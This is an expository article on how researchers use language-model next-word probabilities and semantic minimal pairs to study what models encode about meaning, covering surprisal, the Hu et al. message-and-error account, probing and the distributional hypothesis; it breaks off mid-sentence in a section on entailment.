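# Word predictions and minimal pairs as evidence of what language models encode about meaning

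## What a word-prediction test measures

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots write by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Linguists and computer scientists also use the probabilities to study what a model has learned. If a model gives "The archer released the arrow" a much higher probability than "The archer released the interview", it seems to have learned something about archers, or at least about the word "archer", from its training text. Researchers disagree about how much such a result shows about meaning.

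### From text to a probability

Language models process tokens, which are sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that rework them, and converts the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. These are the next-word probabilities (strictly, next-token probabilities). The model learns to predict well through training. The developers run it over an enormous amount of text, compare each prediction with the token that came next, and slightly adjust the model's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the error.

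Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of what a language model computes. The probability of a whole sentence comes from multiplying these units. Write w1, w2 and so on for the tokens, and read the bar as "given":

P(w1 w2 … wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1 w2) × … × P(wn | w1 … wn−1)

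One run of the model over the sentence gives all the factors. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for looking inside language models, a model computes a prediction at every position of its input, not only the last.

Products of probabilities quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Surprisal is the negative of the log probability, so a less expected word has a higher surprisal. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their product is 1/64. In base-2 logarithms, their surprisals are 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 6, the surprisal of 1/64.

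A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, each below 1, so long sentences tend to be less probable than short ones. Sentences with rare words also tend to be less probable than sentences with common ones. Because of these effects, researchers can learn almost nothing about meaning from a single log probability, such as −30, and they compare log probabilities instead.

### Two ways to compare

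The archer sentence comes from a set of 395 pairs that Vassallo and colleagues published in 2018 and that Hu and Levy used on language models. "The archer released the" is a frame, a fixed context with one slot. The researcher feeds the frame to the model and looks up two numbers, the probability of "arrow" and the probability of "interview". Because both sentences open with the same words, the factors for those words cancel:

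log P(sentence with "arrow") − log P(sentence with "interview") = log P("arrow" | frame) − log P("interview" | frame)

Comparing two words at the end of a frame amounts to comparing two sentences. The weakness of this test is that "arrow" and "interview" are different words. One may be more common in text, or follow "released the" more often regardless of the subject, and either difference would shift the comparison even if "archer" had no effect on the predictions.

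Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, avoid part of this problem by swapping the nouns, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The two sentences contain the same words, and only the nouns' roles differ. Because the sentences differ from the second word on, the factors no longer cancel, and the researcher has to add up the log probabilities of all the words in each sentence. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence has the higher total, with 50% as chance.

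A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. The archer and laptop examples are semantic minimal pairs because all four sentences are grammatical, but one in each pair describes something that doesn't make sense.

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, all now several years old. The models' accuracy was between 93% and 98% on 128 pairs of the laptop type. It fell to between 74% and 84% on 129 pairs with two people in them, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", though accuracy on these pairs rose steadily with model size. People rated the plausible sentence higher in 100% of the laptop pairs and 95% of the nanny pairs. The 100% partly reflects the researchers' decision to drop participants whose ratings did not separate the laptop pairs by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The drop in model accuracy is the more interesting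 result, because the implausible laptop sentences describe impossible events, such as a laptop buying something, while the implausible nanny sentences describe events that people merely think unlikely.

### Where the method came from

In 1953 Wilson L. Taylor described the cloze test, in which people fill in words missing from a text. Psycholinguists often use a version where people see the beginning of a sentence and write the next word. The share of people who write a given word is its cloze probability, a measure of how expected the word is.

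Asking people to complete sentences gives poor estimates for unlikely words, a problem de Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) discuss in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*. They cut their sentences after every word and had about 80 people complete each fragment. In samples of that size, a word that fewer than one person in a thousand would choose almost never turns up, so its measured probability, called its cloze probability, is zero, although few such words are impossible. A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities bear some relation to human expectations. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* reports a strong correlation between cloze probabilities and the estimates of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Both predicted the N400, an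 electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and varies with how well the word fits, but the human estimates predicted it better.

The practice of testing neural networks with paired alternatives comes largely from research on grammar. An English verb agrees with the head of its subject, whatever other nouns come in between, so "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether a network gave the correct verb form the higher probability in sentences from Wikipedia. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences, where misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training on next-word prediction alone was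 not enough for a network to learn this kind of grammar.

Two years later, new results contradicted that conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues got high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian from networks of the same general type trained only on word prediction, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts. Accuracy fell only a little when they replaced the content words with random ones, which made the sentences meaningless but left them grammatical. In the same year as that study, Marvin and Linzen built minimal pairs from templates instead of collecting natural sentences. By 2020 the BLiMP benchmark had 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, according to the short history in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Most of this work tested grammar, though BLiMP includes some semantic phenomena.

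*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used material from the human experiments to test how a language model handles meaning. The test items came from studies in which the N400 did not reflect a difference that people notice when they have time to think. One set reverses roles, so that "which customer the waitress had served" makes sense but "which waitress the customer had served" is odd. Another set follows "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with either "bird" or "tree". BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a masked word from the context on both sides, was very good at linking robins to birds, but its predictions did not change appropriately when "not" was added.

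*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests whether models can interpret rare constructions such as "let alone". Models with more than roughly 400 million parameters broadly succeed, while smaller ones handle the form well but fail completely on the meaning. During training, models learn the form before the meaning. Since 400 million parameters is very small by current standards, BERT's trouble with "not" is specific to early models and doesn't indicate what word prediction can teach.

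The move from grammar to meaning changed how the right answer is determined. The rules of English determine it in an agreement test, whereas a plausibility test relies on human judgements about the world, usually averaged. Those judgements depend on context. "The laptop bought the teacher" is implausible in ordinary life but would be acceptable in a story about talking computers.

### What a result can support

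Suppose a model scores the more plausible sentence higher in 95 of 100 pairs. People draw conclusions of very different strength from results like this.

The sensitivity claim is that the model's output changes systematically with a difference in meaning. A word-prediction test measures this directly, as long as no other difference within the pairs could have changed the score. The representation claim adds that the model has an internal state representing the difference in meaning (such as who bought what) and that the output depends on this state. The understanding claim is that the model understands the sentence.

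"Representation" can be a very loose word in machine learning, where it often covers anything that happens between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a stricter standard. An internal state represents some feature if four things hold:

- the state carries information about the feature
- the system can make use of that information
- using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little
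- the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour

The last condition keeps the idea from covering everything. A street map carries information about the ink it was printed with, but people don't use that information to find their way, so for them the map represents streets.

Yetman also uses a story to show why behaviour alone can't establish representation. Maha is driving home by a route she knows by heart when her partner calls and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have had a map, on paper or in her head, but she could also have tried every road in turn, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in town. If she had come home without the children, that wouldn't have shown that she lacked a map either, since roadworks could have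 blocked the way.

A language model's high score on the laptop pairs could come from fairly shallow statistics about words. Kauf and colleagues tested four much simpler programs on the same sentences. One adds up how strongly the verb is associated with the subject and with the object in a large collection of text, and it picked the plausible sentence in 66% of the laptop pairs. Another, which combines statistics about typical participants in events with averaged word vectors, reached 90%. The nanny pairs are better evidence of what language models encode about meaning, even though the models' scores are lower, because the models scored above chance on them while three of the four simple programs did not.

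Yetman argues that language models do rely on representations at least some of the time, and cites a network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. They left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, and on ordinary games the network still produced legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a list of memorised sequences couldn't do. Yetman takes such results as strong grounds for doubting that the models merely look things up, but still wants evidence from inside the model before saying what any particular state represents.

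The understanding claim has a different problem, which is that people disagree about what it means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), by Chen and colleagues, notes that "understanding" has no universally accepted definition. It discusses a proposal from Mitchell and Krakauer that ties understanding to causal knowledge about concepts. Others hold that symbols need a connection to something outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates that view with Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and describes the field as deeply divided. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose tiers of understanding instead of a yes-or-no answer. Yetman stays neutral, so a model could meet all four of Yetman's conditions without settling this disagreement.

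We are concerned here with whether a model's sensitivity to a difference in meaning shows that it represents that difference. Better test sentences and an examination of the model's internals can settle at least part of this question.

### Hidden states and weights

A language model contains two kinds of numbers that people often confuse, weights and hidden states. Weights are the parameters that training sets, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes afterwards. Hidden states, also called activations, are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer, and they vary with the text. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe activations as representing information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it.

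Researchers examine hidden states in two main ways. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to detect a property in the hidden states, such as whether a sentence is plausible. Or they use an intervention, which alters something inside the model to see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate interventions with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", replacing that one state was enough to change the answer. A probe can't show that a hidden state affects the output, because the state may contain information that the model doesn't use.

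The common phrase "probed the weights" nearly always refers to probing hidden states. In the standard description, from Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the classifier's input is the model's intermediate representation of a text, not its weights. Some methods do decompose the weights themselves, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes them as a small part of a literature that mostly studies activations. These methods are also new. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces one and demonstrates it on a four-layer model. Cao and colleagues have since applied weight decomposition to a model with eight billion parameters, though their main comparison of methods there covers a single weight matrix.

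Training a classifier on a model's hidden states for sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher" can show that those states contain information about plausibility. The weights produced the states, but the classifier doesn't show how, so the result doesn't justify the claim that plausibility "is in the weights".

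## Why a sentence's probability can be evidence about its meaning

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences reveals something about meaning only if meaning affects those probabilities in a known way. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) give an equation for what determines a sentence's probability. They developed it for an argument about grammar, but it also applies to pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in meaning.

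### Messages and errors

The account starts with the people who write the text that models learn from. A writer has a message to convey and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language but sometimes making a mistake. Anyone who sees only the finished sentence can't be sure which message the writer had in mind or whether something went wrong, so the probability of the sentence is a sum over all the possibilities:

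P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence, m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if not. The sum runs over every message and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that a writer wants to convey the message, P(g | m) is the probability of that value of g given the message, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the writer then produces s.

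Hu and colleagues define a message as including the choice of wording as well as the meaning, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two different messages even though they describe the same event. This keeps the mathematics simple, since each message has exactly one correct sentence and each grammatical sentence has exactly one message. An ungrammatical sentence doesn't correctly express any message, so it can only come from a mistake.

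In a simple model of mistakes, a writer makes an error with a small probability ε, and each further error also has a probability of about ε. There are K possible errors at each step. Given the same message, a particular faulty sentence one error away from the correct one is therefore about ε/K times as probable as the correct one. With two errors, the factor is (ε/K)².

Hu and colleagues use these ideas to define two kinds of pair. A meaning-matched pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that is very probably a failed attempt at the same message. A minimal pair is a meaning-matched pair whose sentences differ by a single error. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which also covers pairs of grammatical sentences.

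### Eight strings about the moon

To illustrate the definitions, Hu and colleagues take the eight strings that result from choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The ungrammatical string "A moon emerge" differs from "A moon emerges" by one word and from each of the other two grammatical strings by two words, so it is most likely a botched version of "A moon emerges".

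Pairing each grammatical string with each ungrammatical one gives 15 pairs. Hu and colleagues count all 15 as meaning-matched, and they count the seven in which a single edge joins the two strings as minimal.

People on Earth often write about the moon, less often about a moon, and rarely about several moons emerging, so the three messages differ in frequency. GPT-2's surprisals reflect this difference. The grammatical strings have lower surprisal on average, but the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" has lower surprisal than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

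That reversal occurs in one of the seven minimal pairs, which suggests that two sentences can differ by only one word and still not be matched for meaning. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". The second message is far more common, so the writer probably didn't mean several moons. By the strict definition, the pair shouldn't count as matched, because one faulty string can't be a near-certain attempt at two different messages. Someone building a test should ask which correct sentence a reader would think the writer intended.

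### Why the message cancels in a matched pair

Take a properly matched pair, with s as the grammatical sentence, s′ as the ungrammatical one and m as the message they share.

For s, one term in the sum is much larger than the rest, namely the case where the writer meant m and made no error. The other terms come from writers who meant something else and produced s by accident. Each of those terms contains a factor of ε/K or smaller, so they hardly matter unless a neighbouring message is vastly more common. This leaves

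P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

For s′, every term involves at least one error, because no writer gets to s′ by following the rules. Terms with two or more errors are small enough to ignore, and since the pair is matched, most of the remaining probability comes from m:

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first line by the second removes both (1 − ε) and P(m):

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

Suppose writers make an error 1% of the time, so ε = 0.01, and there are ten possible errors, so K = 10. The ratio of the two sentences' probabilities is then 10/0.01, or 1,000. If the message has a probability of one in a million, the sentences have probabilities of about one in a million and one in a billion. A message that is a thousand times rarer makes both sentences a thousand times less probable, so the ratio is still 1,000. The difference in base-2 log probability is about 10 in both cases. Researchers can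 therefore test grammar with sentences that nobody would write, as long as both sentences in a pair have the same message.

These values of ε and K are only for illustration, and the real ratio depends on the error. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) gives a ratio of about 3.25 for "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" over "The key to the cabinets are rusty". *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The ratio is smaller when the error is common. The pair also isn't perfectly matched, since one sentence mentions several keys and the other only one.

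When the sentences have different messages, the message probabilities no longer cancel. Write m1 for the message of the grammatical sentence and m2 for the most likely message behind the ungrammatical one:

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m1) / P(m2)

With the same numbers as before, the grammatical sentence has the higher probability unless m2 is more than 1,000 times as common as m1. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second sentence is ungrammatical, but it looks like a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", and people write about an unnamed "he" or "she" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. If the message behind the ungrammatical sentence were 5,000 times as common as the other message, the ungrammatical sentence would be five times as probable as the correct one. A model could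 follow the rule for "herself" perfectly and still assign these probabilities, because Cordelia is a rare name.

In an example from Futrell, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. The grammatical sentence uses much rarer words.

### When both sentences are grammatical

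Hu and colleagues apply their equation to grammar. What it implies for tests of meaning is an inference from their model, though a short one. If s1 and s2 are both grammatical, each has a probability of about (1 − ε) times the probability of its message, so

P(s1) / P(s2) ≈ P(m1) / P(m2)

Once ε and K drop out, the probabilities of the messages remain. Researchers try to cancel out the message's probability in a grammar test, but it is what they want to measure in a meaning test. A model that has learned the patterns of its training text well should assign a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher" because writers express the first message more often.

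The ratio reflects how often writers express each message, which may differ from how often each event happens. The equation has no term for the events themselves, so a researcher who treats the ratio as evidence about them has to assume that writing tracks them closely enough, and needs separate evidence for that assumption.

The choice of wording also affects the ratio. Since a message combines a meaning with a way of phrasing it, its probability is the probability of the meaning times the probability of that phrasing given the meaning. The comparison therefore has two parts:

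P(m1) / P(m2) = [P(meaning 1) / P(meaning 2)] × [P(wording 1 | meaning 1) / P(wording 2 | meaning 2)]

For two sentences that mean the same thing, the first part is 1, but the second may not be. If writers used "gave the children presents" 80% of the time and "gave presents to the children" 20% of the time, the first sentence would be four times as probable as the second, even though both describe the same event. Synonyms can have the same effect. A test of meaning therefore works best when the second part is close to 1, as it should be in the laptop sentences, where only the nouns change places.

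Another complication is that the equation describes the distribution of text, while researchers measure a model's estimate of that distribution. Hu and colleagues assume the estimate is reasonably accurate, but this assumption is less safe when both messages are so rare that the training text may contain neither.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested such cases with models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. It compared impossible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", with merely unlikely ones, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". Under certain conditions, every model did worse than chance, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability more often than not. Brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are, and a model that has never seen either sentence may rely on such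 associations. The models are from 2024, and current ones may behave differently, but the finding shows that a model's probabilities can reflect how related the words are when a researcher means to test whether the event is possible.

### Three predictions and their tests

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs from existing English and Chinese datasets. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. For Chinese they used a small GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, both trained on Chinese text.

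The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a matched pair are correlated across pairs, since both depend on the same P(m). If only grammar mattered, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability, close to zero. The correlation should be weaker for pairs whose sentences are less similar in meaning. The researchers measured this similarity with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, producing similar lists for sentences with similar meanings.

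Both parts of the prediction largely held in both languages. This supports the account less than it may seem to, because the sentences in a pair usually share most of their words and have similar lengths, so their probabilities would probably correlate even if the account were wrong about messages.

The second prediction is that the difference between people's acceptability ratings for the two sentences in a matched pair should follow the difference between their log probabilities. People rate a sentence as less acceptable if it contains an error or if its message is implausible. In a matched pair, the effect of plausibility cancels, just as P(m) does. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. In the original studies, native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale.

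The sentences in some of the published pairs were not matched at all. One pair contained a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed the pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling, and found the predicted correlation in both languages.

They also expected this correlation to weaken as the pairs became less closely matched, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese. They suggest several reasons: the English pairs covered a wider range of distances, Chinese speakers' judgements may depend on somewhat different factors, and the model that measured similarity in Chinese may have been worse. The Chinese set also had only 213 pairs, so dividing them into ten groups by distance leaves at most about 21 per group, too few for a steady correlation. The Chinese result is weak evidence against the account,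 but this part of the prediction has support only from English.

The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared within minimal pairs. A grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence chosen at random will usually have different messages, and that difference can easily affect their probabilities more than a grammatical error does.

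This effect can be large. Suppose, as a made-up example, that K/ε is again 1,000 and the logarithms of message probabilities follow a bell curve whose standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1,000. The grammatical sentence has the higher probability in every matched pair, so pair accuracy is 100%. But if one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence are drawn at random, the grammatical one has the higher probability only 76% of the time. This proportion, 0.76, is the AUC. If the standard deviation corresponded to a factor of only ten, the AUC would be 0.98.

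In the English data, Hu and colleagues found pair accuracies of about 80%. When they pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, the AUC was never higher than 0.75, even with scores that corrected for length or word frequency.

Poor separation alone isn't enough to support the account, since a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. The support comes from the contrast with pair accuracy, which is particularly clear in Wang and colleagues' tests of six models on the BLiMP benchmark. On pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", the models' accuracy was 98% or 99%, but the AUC for the same sentences without the pairing was only 0.65 to 0.69. The low AUC therefore can't be due to a lack of sensitivity to the difference between "themselves" and "itself".

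The 20% of pairs that models get wrong are harder to interpret. In the idealised account, a model that has learned the rule gets every properly matched pair right. So a wrong answer could mean either that the model hasn't learned the rule or that the sentences were badly matched, and the total score doesn't show which.

### Can probability separate good from bad sentences without pairs?

Linguists were arguing about probability and grammar long before large language models existed. In 1957 Noam Chomsky gave the example sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to write but which English speakers recognise as grammatical. He expected that if word sequences were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

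In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that researchers overestimate language models by holding them to a different standard from people. People can judge a single sentence without seeing another version of it, while the models were tested on pairs. As Hu and colleagues recount the argument, if probability revealed knowledge of grammar, grammatical sentences should have probabilities above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

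Hu and colleagues reply that their account gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because probability depends on the message as well as the grammar. There is also a simple proof that no such threshold exists for raw probabilities. A language model assigns every string a probability above zero, including ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as they get longer. So for any ungrammatical string, infinitely many grammatical sentences have a lower probability. Hu and colleagues also argue that a fair test should suit whatever it is testing. For example, solving a Rubik's cube is a poor test of a squirrel's intelligence.

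This answers the claim that a model without a threshold has no knowledge of grammar, but it doesn't show that models can judge the grammaticality of a single sentence, as people can. Wang and colleagues looked for that ability in the hidden states. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probe on individual BLiMP sentences, without using the pairing. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for log probability.

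So the hidden states contain information about the grammar of single sentences that is hard to recover from probability alone. The probe still makes many errors at an AUC of 0.79, and it learned the distinction from labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Roni Katzir raised a more fundamental objection in 2023, that the distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the evidence for this as cases where a model, asked directly, prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

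Hu and colleagues agree that probability and grammaticality differ. They argue that a matched pair holds the message constant, so the remaining difference in probability reflects the grammar. They also object to asking models directly, because answering requires other abilities, such as interpreting the word "grammatical". A model trained on text without that word could encode the same grammar but be unable to answer.

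This reply doesn't fully answer Katzir, because the equation describes how people produce text. It treats the message and the grammar as separate variables, but a model could learn the resulting probabilities without separating the two internally. Katzir's claim is partly about the model's internals, so evidence from hidden states is more relevant. Li and Kim examined 25 models and found that a very simple probe could detect grammaticality, and that plausibility and other related properties didn't fully explain its success. Wang and colleagues' probe did better than log probability on grammar but worse on pairs that differed only in plausibility, as one would expect if the two kinds of information are at least partly separate. Both results count against the claim that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to the models, although neither shows that the models use it when they predict words.

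In a later paper, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that matters more for tests of meaning. They compared different kinds of fault by making three odd versions of each ordinary sentence. For example, the ending of "John was craving a glass of cold water" became "water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is a strange thing to want, or "cold laptops", which makes no sense. They tested eight models on 50 items of each kind.

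In all eight models, surprisal was higher for the nonsensical sentences than for the ungrammatical ones. The merely strange sentences had about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and higher surprisal in the eighth. If probability specifically measured grammar, the ungrammatical "water cold" should have had the highest surprisal. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual method to judging whether food is too salty by watching people's faces. If the dishes differ only in salt, every grimace will seem to be a reaction to salt, but too much oregano would also cause a grimace.

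Hu and colleagues' equation leads to the same pattern. "Water cold" is one error away from a common message, so its probability is about ε/K times that of the ordinary sentence. "Cold laptops" contains no error, but its message may be rarer than the ordinary one by an even larger factor. Leivada and colleagues are right that a low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. Their comparison also suggests the solution, since a taster given two dishes that differ only in salt can attribute the difference in taste to the salt. Similarly, the interpretation of a difference in probability depends on how the researcher built the pair. In a test of meaning, both sentences have to be grammatical and about equally natural in wording. Otherwise, the difference may have nothing to do with what they mean.

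## What text reveals about meaning and what it leaves out

A word-prediction test measures patterns of word use. To treat the result as evidence about meaning, a researcher has to assume that these patterns, as the model has learned them, can stand in for meaning. This distributional-proxy assumption combines three claims:

- what people write depends on what words and sentences mean
- the model has learned that dependence from its training text
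- the model produces its probabilities through an internal representation of the meaning

In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) tested which verbs models preferred in a sentence and took the preferences to reflect how the models represent verb meanings. They explicitly relied on the assumption that distribution is "a reliable proxy for meaning".

Researchers can test the claims about writing and learning by examining text and the probabilities models assign to it, but they need evidence from inside the model to test the claim about an internal representation.

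### The distributional hypothesis

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed describing the elements of a language by their distribution, meaning the contexts in which each one occurs. A few years later the linguist J. R. Firth argued that a word can be characterised by the words that occur with it. The distributional hypothesis, which grew out of their work, holds that words with similar distributions have similar meanings. "Tea" and "coffee" both follow "a cup of" and both occur near "drink", so someone who had never heard of tea could work out from enough text that it is something like coffee. The method is limited because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also share many contexts.

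*Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (Westera and Boleda, 2019) takes a strong and a weak version of the distributional hypothesis from the linguist Alessandro Lenci. The strong version holds that the meaning of an expression is an abstraction over all its uses, while the weak version holds only that patterns of use correlate with meaning or make up part of it. Treating patterns of use as a proxy for meaning requires only the weak version.

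Westera and Boleda defend the strong version by narrowing what counts as the meaning of an expression. "The red cat is chasing a mouse" can describe an animal or, in the right situation, a red car driving behind a motorbike. They conclude that it is speakers, not words, who refer to things, and that truth and entailment also belong to what a speaker means on a particular occasion. They add that a list of numbers computed from the contexts of "cat" describes the word, not the animal. It can reflect that "cat" is a common noun and how people tend to use it, whereas having fur and four legs is part of the concept of a cat. If a model prefers "The cat meowed" to "The cat barked", it has learned something about how people write about cats, which reveals facts about cats only to the extent that the writing is accurate.

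People can also learn a word's distribution without giving it a meaning. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people read sentences with an invented verb, "blorked". One participant worked out that white things blork red things but couldn't think of a word with a similar meaning. Only five of the 40 participants in that experiment identified any meaning for the verb. More people did in a second experiment, but there was no evidence that identifying a meaning helped them extend the verb from active to passive sentences. So a person, or presumably a model, can correctly predict which words go with a verb without having attached a meaning to it.

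### The octopus and the replies

Bender and Koller (2020) went further in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), arguing that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the dispute had started with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. That intent concerns the world outside language, so a system given only the words has only one side of the relation. Bender and Koller extend the argument to conventional meaning, which is what stays constant across all of an expression's uses, because it also connects words to things outside language.

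In their best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that was the usual reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

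Bender and Koller sent a similar plea for help to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. That expectation now looks doubtful. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) cites a study in which a language model passed the test. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers also train the chatbots of 2025 on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images.

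Other replies question the definition of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. If meaning includes sense as well as reference, a model could capture part of the meaning of its words without any contact with the things they refer to.

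Another reply is that the relations among a model's internal states may mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces this reply to Anders Søgaard. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence for this kind of correspondence. The lists of numbers that language models compute for words can be mapped onto those that vision models compute for images, precisely enough to find the right visual concept from text. An octopus with this kind of map might place coconuts closer to mangoes than to nails, but it couldn't pick out a coconut on the beach until someone matched the map to the objects.

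Minimal pairs compare sentences with each other, so they don't require a model to identify the objects that words refer to. Even if Bender and Koller are right about reference, text might still carry information about how the meanings of sentences are related. Entailment is a good test case because linguists can define it exactly.

### How entailment could show up in text

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that entailment could be recovered from a model that perfectly captured the probabilities of texts, as long as writers behave in a certain way.

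Their simplest version assumes that writers pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. Under this assumption, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where xy is a text made up of x followed by y.

A made-up language with two sentences shows how to test for entailment using only the probabilities of texts. The sentence x means "I have at least two cats" and y means "I have at least one cat". Half the writers have one cat and half have two. Writers with one cat can only write y, while writers with two cats write x or y with equal probability. The texts xy and xx therefore have the same probability, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so x entails y. But yx has a probability of 1/8 and yy has 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, because writers with one cat always write yy. These probabilities differ, so y doesn't entail x.

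Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues turned this into a more realistic model, which their follow-up paper writes as

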